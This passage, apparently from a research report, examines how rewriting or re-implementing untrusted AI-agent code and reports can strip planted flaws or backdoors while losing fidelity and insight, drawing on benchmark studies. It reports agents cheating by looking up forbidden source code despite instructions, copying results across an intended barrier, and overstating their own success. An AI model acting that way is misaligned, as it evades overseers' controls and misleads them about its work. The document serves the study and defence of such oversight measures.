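| APPS | 1,265 | 406 (32.1%) | 91 | 7.2% |
| All | 3,538 | 933 (26.4%) | 202 | 5.7% |

APPS has the longest programs and the most tests, about 21 per problem compared with 3 for MBPP. Its tests still missed a slightly larger share of the faulty rewrites, so the number of tests is a poor guide to how well they catch faults.

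*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) warns against presenting these results as rates for every attempt. If the 830 discarded rewrites count as attempts, the silent error rate falls to 4.6%. But for someone who has a rewrite that passed its tests, the relevant error rate is 7.2% (202 of 2,807), assuming that all 2,605 rewrites that matched the original also passed.

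The study treats a program that fails on one input in 2,000 the same as one that fails on every input, so it does not show how much the errors would affect a user. It may also have missed some faults, as fuzzing can. Its models are old, and its programs are far shorter than 2,000 lines of training code.

### Newer models and larger programs

Wang and colleagues asked six recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to speed up 60 programs of 18 to 48,000 lines without changing their behaviour. A rewrite passed only if it matched the original on all of a fixed set of hidden checks, typically 57. Between 57% and 80% of rewrites passed, depending on the model.

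Half of these tasks required translating the program into another language, which is closer to re-implementation. When the models edited the program in its own language, 86.5% of rewrites passed every check. The failures could be narrow. One rewrite of a program that handles network addresses passed 1,564 of 1,567 individual tests but broke a few obscure rules.

Correct rewrites could also be worse than the original in ways that comparing outputs does not detect. Of the 774 that passed, 208 were slower than the original, and one image-reading program became about 30 times slower. A slowdown that large could turn a one-day training run into a month-long one.

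Rewriting for readability seems to do less damage. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, had GPT-5.1 rewrite short Java programs five times in a row. Of the 59,489 unit tests they ran on the 154 programs with usable tests, 1,070 (1.8%) failed. Even the unmodified programs failed some tests because of the researchers' setup. Each further rewrite lowered the pass rate by less than one percentage point. The new faults were usually in edge cases such as empty inputs.

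The 1.8% is a share of tests and the 5.7% is a share of programs, so the two can't be compared directly. Suppose 100 programs have 20 tests each, and rewriting breaks one test in each of 20 programs. Then 1% of the tests fail, but 20% of the programs are faulty.

In larger projects, rewriting one file can also break others that rely on it. In *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rewrite 150 files from 15 Java projects. Of the 1,455 complete rewrites, 7.3% lacked a function that another file still appeared to call. A second automatic check flagged 19.9% for possible changes in behaviour, such as altered conditions or error handling.

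The researchers did not compile the rewritten projects, so these warnings come from programs that search the text for patterns. The broadest category, "high contract/dependency risk", covered 93.8% of rewrites, but five changes to a file's imports and dependencies were enough for a rewrite to be included. Of the 65 rewrites with conclusive test results, five (7.7%) broke a test. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 17%.

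A Java compiler would catch many broken references between files. Python, which most training code uses, usually reports a missing function only when the program tries to call it. If a rewriter renames the function that saves the trained model but forgets to update one call to it, the program may train for a week before it crashes.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | Code | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
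| Dristi and Dwyer | Short Python problems | 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs | 26.4% of rewrites differed, 5.7% silently |
| Peitek and colleagues | Short Java programs | Existing unit tests | 1.8% of tests failed |
| Waseem and colleagues | Single files in Java projects | Text patterns, with a few tests | 7.3% of rewrites with a broken link, 5 of 65 with a failed test |
| Wang and colleagues, same language only | 18 to 48,000 lines | Every hidden check must match | 13.5% of rewrites failed |

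The instruction is one reason for the differences. Making a program faster often requires a new algorithm, while making it more readable may require little more than new names and shorter functions. A sanitizer meant only to replace an agent's wording probably needs the second kind of change.

Open-ended instructions also lead to unnecessary edits. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked five models to improve the same code ten times in a row. Most of the improvement in code quality came from the first request, but the models left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. Although the study did not count bugs, every unnecessary edit could introduce one. A sanitizer should therefore make a single pass with a specific goal.

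Larger programs have more places where bugs can occur, but size alone does not determine the risk. *RefactorAssist* (2026) found almost the same pass rate for rewrites of single functions and of whole classes, which group several functions together.

The strength of the check also matters. Peitek and colleagues used existing tests, and tests of this kind missed a fifth of the faulty rewrites in the fuzzing study. Fuzzing would probably have made their result worse. If existing tests also missed a fifth of the 13.5% that failed in the same-language tasks, about 3% of those rewrites would contain silent errors. This is a rough guess, since some of the failures may have been obvious and the tests for other programs may be better or worse.

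### Code with random output

Wang and colleagues ran candidate programs five times and discarded 31 tasks because the output varied between runs. Most training code would fail this test, so the published error rates come mainly from programs other than training code.

Evaluators can remove some of the randomness by fixing the seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices. But if the rewritten program makes those choices in a different order, such as shuffling the data before setting the starting parameters instead of afterwards, the same seed leads to a different and equally valid run. Rounding can also cause differences if the rewritten program adds numbers in a different order. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, but (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, and thousands of training steps can magnify this difference.

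Evaluators can compare the original and rewritten code exactly only where the program has no randomness, such as in the learning rate at each step. For the final accuracy, they should run the training several times with each version and compare the two sets of results. Nobody knows beforehand what accuracy is right, but a faithful rewrite should produce the same range of accuracies as the original.

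The number of runs depends on the standard deviation between runs, σ, and the smallest drop worth detecting, d. Rearranging the earlier formula for the smallest detectable difference gives

n ≈ 2 × (2.8 × σ / d)²

runs of each version, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With σ = 0.4 points and d = 0.5 points, this is 2 × 2.24² ≈ 10. The formula slightly underestimates small samples, so the answer is about 11 runs of each version, or 22 in total. Detecting a drop of 0.25 points takes about 41 of each. A drop of 0.9 points, like the one in the earlier example of a bug that halved the schedule's gain, takes only about five.

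As with other kinds of sanitizing, evaluators should decide in advance the largest drop in accuracy they will accept. If that margin is 0.5 points and the two versions really are equally accurate, 11 runs of each also give about an 80% chance of showing that any drop is smaller than that.

But the agent's claim is about a gain, and a bug that lowers accuracy equally under both schedules doesn't change the gain. To test whether the gain has changed by 0.5 points, evaluators need to run both schedules in both versions of the program. This takes about 20 runs in each of the four groups, or 80 in total, because the noise in all four averages adds up.

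Averages can also hide occasional failures. If a rewrite makes one run in 20 collapse, there is a 57% chance that none of 11 runs will collapse. Evaluators should look at individual results and training curves as well as the final average. Shorter runs take less compute but can miss faults. A 400-step run, for example, ends before the learning rate should start to fall.

### Bugs that ordinary tests miss

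Some common mistakes in training code leave a program that runs and produces believable results:

- **A changed default.** The original tells PyTorch to shuffle the training data. The rewriter omits that setting, and PyTorch's data loader does not shuffle unless told to. The model now sees the examples in the same order on every pass.
- **A shifted schedule.** To save memory, the original processes four small batches of data before each update of the parameters. The rewriter advances the schedule after every batch, so the 500-step rise ends after 125 updates.
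- **Leakage between training and test data.** The original separates the test images first and then makes several cropped copies of each training image. The rewriter makes the copies first and then divides them at random, so parts of the same image end up on both sides.
- **Altered numerical precision.** The rewriter stores the parameters in bfloat16, a compact number format, to save memory. The next number after 1 in this format is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a parameter of 1 has no effect. Small updates late in training can disappear.

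A unit test that runs a few training steps on a handful of images would probably pass in all four cases. Comparing final accuracies might reveal the faults, but leakage usually raises accuracy, and evaluators who look only for a drop would mistake the increase for a real improvement. They should investigate unexpected gains as well.

Direct checks take less compute than dozens of training runs. Evaluators can print every setting that the two programs actually use, including defaults, and compare the lists. They can record the learning rate after each update, confirm that no source image appears in both the training and test data, and check the number format of the parameters. These checks also show where the fault is, whereas lower accuracy only suggests that there is one.

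### When a rewrite repairs a bug

A rewriter may also remove bugs, so counting every difference as damage can overstate the loss. This is unlikely to change the fuzzing study's results much, because its originals were reference solutions, but an AI agent's research code will contain more bugs to fix.

Fuzzing can show that two programs differ, but not which is right. For each difference, someone has to decide whether the rewriter introduced a fault, fixed one, replaced one with another, or made a harmless change. This requires evidence beyond the two programs, such as the agent's description of the experiment. If the original had the leak described above and the rewriter fixed it, accuracy might fall from 72.8% to 71.5%, even though the new figure is more trustworthy.

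Repairs should count as negative losses in the average, but evaluators should also report new faults separately. Suppose one sanitizer introduces six faults in 100 programs and repairs five, while another introduces one and repairs none. If all faults are weighted equally, both sanitizers have the same average loss, even though the first introduces six times as many faults.

There is little reason to expect repairs to cancel out new faults. Peitek and colleagues found that later rewrites only occasionally fixed problems from earlier ones. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, agents that added features to software without outside feedback eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed.

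A rewriter who finds a bug should report it as well as fix it. The agent's figure of 72.8% came from the faulty program, so if the rewriter fixes the bug without saying so, the team is left with a report that its code can no longer reproduce.

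## Checking re-implementations

Re-implementers work from a written description of the original program or from watching it run. Fuzzing and repeated training runs can test the new program as they do a rewritten one. But when a test fails, evaluators must also ask whether the re-implementer could have known the correct behavior.

A description can convey a program's purpose, its exact settings and the reasons for them, as long as the writer includes them. Observation shows exactly what the program does in the cases someone tries, including its bugs, but gives no reasons and leaves all other cases open. For the function that sets the learning rate, the differences look like this:

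| Feature of the original | Does a description convey it? | Does observation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rate rises for 500 steps | If the writer gives the number | If someone prints the rate at every step |
| A special rule for runs of exactly 500 steps | Probably not, because it looks like a minor detail | If someone tries 500 steps |
| The reason for choosing 500 | If the writer knows it and includes it | No |
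| A bug that makes the rate fall too fast | Not if the writer describes the intended schedule | Yes |
| A hidden function that a secret setting switches on | If the writer finds it | If someone happens to try that setting |

The last row is the reason to re-implement untrusted code. But the re-implementer can miss the special rule for 500 steps in the same way it can miss the hidden function.

Observation works best for programs that run quickly. A re-implementer can try thousands of inputs on a tool that runs in a fraction of a second, but a training program may take days to produce one result, which will vary from run to run. Re-implementers of training code will therefore rely mainly on descriptions, though they can observe quick parts such as the learning-rate function.

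### Rebuilding an analysis from its description

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, had AI agents redo the statistical analyses in 48 economics and political science papers. The experiment had four steps:

1. A model read each paper and wrote a description of its methods without the results. Another copied the tables, and the researchers blanked out the numbers.
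2. An agent received the description, the blank tables and the original data. It wrote new programs to fill in the tables, with no access to the paper, its results or its code.
3. A program compared each number with the published one, cell by cell.
4. Another agent, which could see both sets of code, looked for the cause of each discrepancy.

This is close to how a team might sanitize an untrusted program, because only the description and the data cross the barrier. The barrier has to be enforced, since agents often copied the results in early trials where they could see them. So the researchers searched the final runs for forbidden files and for results that an agent had typed in instead of computing.

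About a third of the 14,214 numbers in the tables were regression coefficients, which estimate how much one quantity changes with another. A coefficient's sign gives the direction of the change. For the three best of the seven agent systems, 85% to 91% of the signs matched the published ones. Matching signs is a fairly easy test, because guessing "positive" every time would have been right 68% of the time.

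The best system, GPT-5.4 in an agent program called OpenCode, produced over 80% of its coefficients within 1.96 standard errors of the published values. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary between samples, and 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate give the usual 95% confidence interval.

This test is also more lenient than it sounds. The agents had the same data as the original researchers, so a correct program should give the same coefficient apart from rounding. If a paper reports a coefficient of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.25, the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.99. A re-implementation that gives 0.02 would then pass both tests, even though the effect has almost disappeared.

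The published rates also leave out coefficients that the agents failed to produce. The best system produced 86% of them. Combining this with the other rates gives a rough picture of what happens to 100 coefficients:

| Result for the best system | Coefficients out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Produced | 86 |
| Produced with the right sign | 78 |
| Within 1.96 standard errors | At least 69 |
| Exactly right after rounding | At least 34 |

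A user can see that 14 coefficients are missing. Up to 17 others are outside the interval but not marked as wrong, so they are potential silent errors. Some may be harmless, since Kohler and colleagues found that most of the very large discrepancies they inspected came from mismatched units, such as dollars in the paper and cents in the data. Evaluators should convert units before comparing results.

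A single re-implementation is also a poor guide to what a description can convey. Kohler and colleagues ran two of the systems three times on 20 papers. The overall grade of a table rarely changed much, but the same coefficient differed between two runs by more than 1.96 standard errors in 25% to 32% of cases. An evaluator who commissions only one re-implementation could easily blame the description for an error that a second attempt would not repeat.

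### Tracing errors to the description or the implementer

An error can enter when someone describes the code or when someone implements the description. Kohler and colleagues had an extra stage, because a model extracted the methods from each paper before the agent saw them. To find the source of an error, their automated auditor compared each stage with the one before it:

| Comparison | Source of the error if they disagree |
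|---|---|
| Original code and paper | The paper omits or misstates something |
| Paper and extracted methods | The extraction lost or changed something |
| Extracted methods and new code | The agent did not follow the description |

The auditor also checked for missing data. It attributed the largest share of the discrepancies to the papers and the next largest to the agents. One paper did not explain how its dataset coded political parties. Claude Code wrongly assumed that 100 meant Democrats, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed that 200 did.

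A capable re-implementer can hide the gaps in a poor description by guessing well, but each gap adds a chance of error. If a description leaves five choices open and the re-implementer guesses each correctly 80% of the time, the chance of getting all five right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

The auditor's attributions are only a rough guide to the source of a discrepancy. Human reviewers confirmed that 49 of 53 discrepancies were meaningful, but agreed with the auditor about the source of only 33 of those 49. They disagreed with it about six and were unsure about ten. Two people who labelled the same 27 discrepancies agreed on the source of only 13. Attributions also varied with the choice of auditor. In a subset of the papers, GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% of discrepancies to the agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 44.6% of the same discrepancies to it.

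It is often a matter of opinion whether a description was unclear or the implementer misread it. To help settle the question, evaluators can give the same description to several re-implementers who work separately. If the description of a learning-rate schedule omits the warmup length, for example, five re-implementers might choose 100, 500, 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000 steps. This disagreement suggests a gap in the description. Agreement is weaker evidence that the description is clear, since models can all misread an instruction in the same way.

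The evaluators can then add "500 steps" to the description and give it to five new re-implementers. If all five now use 500, the fault was in the description. If one still uses 1,000, that person or model has made an implementation error.

Kohler and colleagues tried something similar with the whole description. For ten papers, they replaced the structured list of methods with ordinary prose that left out the exact specification of each table column. The average grade fell by about a third of a step, which was within the range of variation between repeated runs. The coarser description may have made little difference to the grades, but ten papers are too few to be sure.

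Better tests or a more capable implementer can fix a faulty implementation, but neither can reliably supply a number that the description omits. Someone has to find it in the original and add it to the description. Each addition also lets more of the original through the barrier, so a team that does not trust the original will want to add only what the new program needs.

### Why low success without code is not the cost of withholding it

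*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) tested re-implementation in machine learning by giving four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major conference in the field. For each paper, it chose one result in advance, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of test images, and fixed a tolerance and a computing budget. A separate model graded the attempts from the logs and output files, without relying on the agents' own reports.

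The researchers grouped the papers by what their authors had released. Here "weights" means the parameters of the trained model.

| Released | Papers | Best success rate | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% | 14 papers (41%) |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% | 9 papers (27%) |
| Data only | 33 | 15% | 4 papers (12%) |

These rates are probably not the best that current AI systems can do. The researchers left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and each agent made only one attempt per paper. People also find the task hard. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort to reproduce 255 papers without the authors' code, which succeeded for 162 of them, or 64%.

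The two groups contain different papers, so the 26-percentage-point difference between them (41% versus 15%) may not measure the effect of withholding code and weights. Researchers who release everything may also describe their methods more carefully, or work on problems that are easier to reproduce. The difference could then exist even if the agents never opened the code. It could also understate the effect, if people are more likely to release code for complicated methods that nobody could rebuild without it.

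The tasks also differ. An agent with the weights may only have to test a finished model, while an agent without the code has to write the method and train the model. Agents given more material did not always do better, since three of the four had a higher average grade on the papers without weights than on the papers with everything.

Two smaller problems add to this. The 41% and the 15% come from different agents, since Muse Spark 1.2 did best on the papers without code. The groups are also small, so 14 successes in 34 papers is compatible with a true rate from 26% to 58%, and 5 in 33 with a rate from 7% to 31%.

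### A paired test of withholding code

To measure the cost of withholding code, evaluators need to test the same papers with and without it:

1. Choose papers with released code, and run that code to confirm that it produces the published result.
2. Give an agent the paper, the data and the code.
3. In a separate session, give the same agent the same paper and data without the code. Keep the target and budget the same, and withhold the weights in both sessions.
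4. Repeat both conditions several times to see how much the results vary by chance.
5. Compare the results paper by paper.

Suppose a test of 60 papers, with one attempt in each condition for simplicity, gives these results:

| | Succeeds without code | Fails without code |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with code | 8 papers | 16 papers |
| Fails with code | 3 papers | 33 papers |

The agent succeeds on 24 papers with the code (40%) and 11 without it (18%). The cost of withholding the code is therefore

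(16 − 3) / 60 ≈ 22 percentage points

with a 95% interval of about 9 to 35. Only the 19 papers where the outcome changed affect this estimate. The three papers on which the agent succeeded only without code could be due to chance. They could also be cases where the code misled it. In seven of the *RECLAIM* papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper.

Salunkhe and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark with a similar design, AutoExperiment. It removes up to five functions from the working programs of four papers, so each paper stays the same while the amount of code provided varies. But four papers are too few to represent machine learning research, and removing a few functions is a milder change than withholding the whole program.

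Verifying the original in step 1 is essential. Kohler and colleagues began with 109 papers that the Institute for Replication, which organizes checks of published social science, had examined. Only 59 reproduced perfectly from their own code and data. If an evaluator used all 109, many apparent failures of re-implementation could be caused by problems with the originals.

The original should also run on the same machines as the new program. In 76 of the 400 *RECLAIM* attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but missed the target. Nobody had reproduced the originals on the researchers' computers, so Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell whether the misses came from the agents' mistakes or from random variation and different hardware.

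If a model was trained on the published code, withholding that code removes only part of the model's information about it, so the test underestimates the research value lost. A team can avoid this by using unpublished programs that its own AI agents wrote.

To evaluate sanitizing, the test needs a third condition, in which the agent works from a description written for re-implementers by someone with the original code open. A published paper is a poor substitute for such a description. If an agent succeeds on 40% of papers with the code, 32% with the description and 18% with only the paper, then having to re-implement from the description lowers the success rate by 8 percentage points, and the description raises it by 14 points over the paper alone.

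### Giving the implementer something to check against

The *RECLAIM* logs suggest that a good description should include numbers that a re-implementation can be checked against. The agents' most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Of those 63 attempts, 38 were on papers without code. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before spending computing time on it.

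Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing time budget, so more compute would not have helped most of these agents unless something had prompted them to continue.

A describer can encourage such checks by including intermediate results as well as the final accuracy. For the learning-rate schedule, these could be the rates at steps 250, 500 and 10,000, the number of parameters in the model, and the training error after the first 100 steps. If the new program gives the wrong rate at step 250, the re-implementer can find the mistake in seconds. The describer has to verify these numbers first, because a wrong one would lead the re-implementer to copy a bug.

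Evaluators should withhold some expected results and should not accept the implementer's own verdict. The *RECLAIM* agents reported success in 128 attempts, but the grader confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes but had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, with 19 reported and 27 actual successes.

### Rebuilding programs from their behaviour

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark from the research organizations Epoch AI and METR, tests whether an AI agent can re-implement a program without reading its code. The agent can run the original program on any input, and it receives the documentation and some example tests. Its new program must give exactly the same output as the original on every test. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests from agents, so an agent cannot succeed by storing the expected answers.

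The 25 target programs include gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, failing on a rarely used command for editing dates. Strictly, they did not solve the task, but most users would never notice the difference.

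Epoch AI says the benchmark is not fully solved. Its leaderboard now covers only the 15 medium and large programs and counts only complete solutions. Each agent makes three attempts at every task, with up to seven days for each.

Memorization may have contributed to these results. The target programs are mostly open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened the models for signs of memorization. The models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of the successes, but Epoch AI cannot rule out that it helped. An AI agent's new research code will not be in any model's training data, so re-implementers may do somewhat worse on it.

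*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the full source code of programs and asked them to translate it into another programming language. Translation differs from re-implementation in the sense used here, and it protects less well because a translator can carry a planted flaw across line by line. But the benchmark shows how well agents can rebuild a program when they have all the information.

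The agents passed an average of 91.3% of hidden tests on projects under 10,000 lines, but only 15.3% on projects above 50,000. If the overall averages give every project equal weight, the average for projects in between was about 60%. The agents could read every line, so missing information cannot explain the drop. An evaluator who sees a poor re-implementation of a large program should therefore not assume that the description was inadequate.

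The size of the fall is uncertain because the smallest group has only three projects, one of them 14 lines long, with 89 tests between them. The large projects are also different programs from the small ones, so they may be harder partly for reasons other than size. The agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since surpassed. The later gotree result came from re-implementing a 16,000-line program without access to its code, but with far more time and feedback.

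### The dispute over ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a task similar to MirrorCode's, and the agents did much worse. They could run each of 200 programs and read its documentation, but had no access to its code or the internet. None of the nine models rebuilt any program well enough to pass every test. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs.

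*ProgramBench* does not show the agents any of its tests. Another AI agent wrote the tests after exploring the original source code, so it could have found functions that the documentation does not mention. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this happened. It gives the example of seqtk, a program for analysing biological sequences, whose tests reportedly use two commands missing from the documentation the agents received.

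This contradicts a claim by Yang and colleagues, who audited all 200 programs and found no test that used a command or option missing from the documentation. They also point out that an agent can discover any behaviour by running the right command, but the agent has to think of that command first, and may have nothing to suggest it. John Yang told Snorkel AI, an AI company, that people had also called his earlier benchmark, SWE-bench, impossible when it appeared. His experience is a reason to be patient with hard benchmarks, but it does not answer the objection about seqtk.

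If the objection is right, it could help explain why no model passed every test, because a single test of an undiscoverable command would make complete success impossible. Passing every test is hard in any case, since the typical program has 770 of them. An agent with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test would pass them all only 46% of the time.

The objection is less convincing as an explanation for the 3%. Hidden commands alone could keep the best model below 95% on nearly every program only if they accounted for more than 5% of the tests in each of those programs, and one example is not enough to show that.

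Differences in effort may explain more of the gap between the two benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on each *ProgramBench* program, compared with $251 on gotree. The time limit was rarely the reason, since agents chose to submit their work in 98.1% of runs. MirrorCode agents can run the visible tests as often as they like, so they know when something is still wrong. *ProgramBench* agents have to invent their own checks and may wrongly believe they have finished. Newer models may do better, although Stanford AIMS Lab's *ProgramBench* entry, which covers 12 models, still lists it as unsaturated.

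A benchmark meant to measure an agent's skill should not test behaviour the agent has no way of knowing about. But someone who sanitizes a program needs to know about all the behaviour that disappears. Losing the two seqtk commands harms any users who relied on them, even though the re-implementer did nothing wrong. If the hidden behaviour was a backdoor, the sanitizer wanted to remove it.

Evaluators can divide their tests into two sets. The first should cover only behaviour that the description or documentation mentions, so failures suggest that the implementer made a mistake. The second should cover behaviour that only a reader of the original code would know about. For each failure in the second set, someone has to decide whether the user needs the missing function.

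In a separate experiment, *ProgramBench* gave four of the models internet access but told them not to cheat. Automated judges flagged three of them for cheating on 20% to 36% of the programs, mostly by looking up the source code. The judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of the programs for those models, so checking for copying afterwards is unreliable. A team that re-implements code because it distrusts the original should keep the original where the re-implementer cannot reach it.

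### Reporting partial recovery

Counting only complete successes can hide large differences between re-implementers. On the *RECLAIM* papers with code and data but no weights, the four agents fully reproduced 15% to 27% of the results. When partial reproductions also counted, Muse Spark succeeded on 23 of the 33 papers, DeepSeek on 22 and MiniMax on 9.

Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how much of a program works, and that even one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. A new training program might pass 95% of its tests and still be useless because it doesn't save the trained model. By contrast, the one test that gotree failed hardly matters to most users.

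It helps to sort results by what the user can do with them. Suppose 20 re-implementers each rebuild the agent's training program. In the units of the earlier example, the team ends up with 42 if it has the original and 20 if it has no artifact. A program that cannot resume an interrupted run leaves the team with 39, because it notices the problem and uses 3 to repair it. A program with a silent error that misleads the team leaves it with 18.

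| Result | Programs | Value of each |
|---|---|---|
| Fully working | 6 | 42 |
| Cannot resume an interrupted run | 8 | 39 |
| Does not run | 4 | 20 |
| Silently wrong | 2 | 18 |

The average value is 34, so re-implementation loses 8 compared with the original. An evaluator who valued anything short of full success the same as having no artifact would get an average of 26.6 and a loss of 15.4, almost twice as much. The 30% success rate also doesn't distinguish the two silently wrong programs from the four that fail to run, although the silently wrong ones do more harm.

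Matching output may not be enough for a team that wants to develop the program further. The typical *ProgramBench* solution that passed at least 75% of its tests had 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the typical original. A shorter program is quicker to inspect for planted flaws, but it may be shorter because functions are missing. Code packed into a few files can also be harder to extend. Evaluators can test how easy each version is to extend by having new developers add to it, as Borg and colleagues did.

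## Finding out whether insights were dropped

A sanitized artifact can keep every claim on the checker's list and still lose insights, which are often in side remarks. In the running example, the agent's report might contain these:

| Kind of insight | What the agent wrote | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| An odd result mentioned in passing | "One run reached 74.1% after a restart" | Find out whether restarting helps |
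| A failed attempt | "With a rise of 100 steps, two runs collapsed" | Avoid repeating it |
| The reason for a setting | "We chose 500 steps because large batches made early training unstable" | Try a shorter rise with small batches |
| A link between two findings | "The small models also had larger batches, which may be why they gained more" | Test batch size before blaming model size |

The link between two facts is especially easy to lose. A claim inventory might list that the small models gained more and that they had larger batches, and both facts could survive sanitization. But if the editor cuts the sentence that connects them, readers may not realize that the apparent limit on model size is really a limit on batch size. They could work it out themselves, but probably won't if the facts are ten pages apart.

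An inventory of every sentence would catch all four losses, but it would have hundreds of entries and nothing to separate these four from the trivial ones.

Brief remarks about failure can represent a lot of work. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) examined 24,008 runs by AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks. Failed exploration that never reached the finished artifact accounted for 90.2% of the cost. Many failures are uninformative, so this figure doesn't measure lost insight. But if a report describes its failures, cutting those few sentences may cause someone else to repeat the failed work.

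Poor work can also contain insights. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts review two papers by AI agents. The experts rejected both but found a few minor results interesting. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but one agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not. The expert who reviewed that paper called it "dense and heavily hedged", and an editor shortening it could easily have cut the interesting result.

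### Listing insights before sanitizing

The easiest test is to ask two or more experts to read the original before anyone sanitizes it. Each expert separately lists everything in it that would change what they do next, and names the decision it would change. For the remark about model size, an expert might write "test the schedule at 2 billion parameters before using it at 7 billion". Someone else then checks whether each insight is still stated in the sanitized version, can be worked out only by combining other facts, or is missing.

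Experts will miss some insights, but comparing their lists gives a rough idea of how many. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the lists have a and b entries, and c entries appear on both, then

total number of insights ≈ a × b / c

Suppose one expert lists eight insights, another lists six, and four are on both lists. The second expert found half of the first one's insights, so six is probably about half of the total, which would be about 12. The two lists contain ten different insights, so about two are missing from both. The number missing is probably higher, because both experts tend to notice the obvious insights.

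This test shows only whether an insight is still in the text. It can't show whether readers notice it.

### Asking readers what they would do

Evaluators can test whether sanitization removed insights by giving each reader either the original or the sanitized version and asking questions about it. The questions should be about decisions and must not reveal what is missing. "Does the gain hold above 1 billion parameters?" is a bad question because it alerts readers of the sanitized version that the gain may depend on model size. A better one is "You have a 7-billion-parameter model and enough compute for one large training run. What would you do first, and why?" Graders should not know which version each reader had.

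As before, evaluators also need a group with no report, because some people will think of testing a smaller model first without any prompting. Suppose each group has 40 readers:

| Version | Readers who would test a smaller model first |
|---|---|
| Original | 28 (70%) |
| Sanitized | 8 (20%) |
| No report | 6 (15%) |

The original raises the share by 55 percentage points and the sanitized version by only 5, which could easily be due to chance. Without the third group, an evaluator might conclude that a fifth of readers still got the insight from the sanitized version.

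Language models are cheaper to use as readers than people, but a cautious model might recommend a small test no matter what it reads. The group with no report would also reveal this problem.

### Carrying out the next experiment

In a use test, matched researchers or agents carry out the next experiment using either the original or the sanitized version. Evaluators can pair teams with similar skills and equipment, then toss a coin to decide which team in each pair gets the original. *The Last Human-Written Paper* used a similar approach to test a new format for research records, checking whether agents could understand, reproduce and extend earlier work.

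Suppose the new schedule has a 45% chance of working on a team's 7-billion-parameter model. As in the earlier example with a large penalty for failure, success is worth +100 and failure −140. This time, the team can first run a pilot on a 2-billion-parameter model. Running the pilot subtracts 25 from the payoff and, to keep the example simple, always shows whether the schedule will work on the large model.

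A team with the original report knows about the possible size limit and estimates the chance of success correctly. Its options are:

- decline: 0
- go straight to the large model: 0.45 × 100 − 0.55 × 140 = −32
- run the pilot first: 0.45 × 100 − 25 = 20

It therefore runs the pilot. If the sanitized report omits the size limit, its readers might put the chance of success at 85%. They would expect 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 140 = 64 from going straight to the large model and 0.85 × 100 − 25 = 60 from running the pilot first. So they skip the pilot, and their true expected payoff is −32. The omission lowers the expected payoff by 20 − (−32) = 52. The loss was only 32 in the earlier example because that team could only adopt or decline, while here the remark about the size limit also prompts a useful experiment.

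The result of a single use test could still be misleading:

| What happens at 7 billion parameters | Original, with pilot | Sanitized, no pilot | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The schedule fails (55% chance) | −25 | −140 | 115 |
| The schedule works (45% chance) | 75 | 100 | −25 |

The average loss is 0.55 × 115 − 0.45 × 25 = 52, as before. But if the schedule happens to work, the team without the warning does better, so dropping the warning looks like an improvement. Evaluators should therefore use many reports, or score each team's plan by its expected payoff instead of its outcome.

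Real teams also won't all react the same way. If 80% of teams with the original run the pilot, and 10% of teams with the sanitized version do so on their own initiative, the average loss is (0.8 − 0.1) × 52 = 36.4.

Use tests are expensive. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent six days and $3,000 of model usage for one research question, plus computing time for experiments. At that rate, a test of 50 reports with one agent per version could cost $300,000 in model usage alone. It would be cheaper to have every team write a plan, then pay for experiments only where the plans differ.

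Agents may also be too insensitive to warnings to be good test subjects. Both agents in the main experiment by Kirgis and colleagues gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that, even when automated reviewers kept rejecting their drafts. An agent that ignores warnings will do equally badly with either version. Adding a prominent warning to a few copies would show whether the agents have this problem.

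### Know-how that written descriptions miss

A use test can also reveal the loss of know-how that nobody listed because nobody realized it mattered. In the classic study, *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories who were trying to build a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. He later visited the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain.

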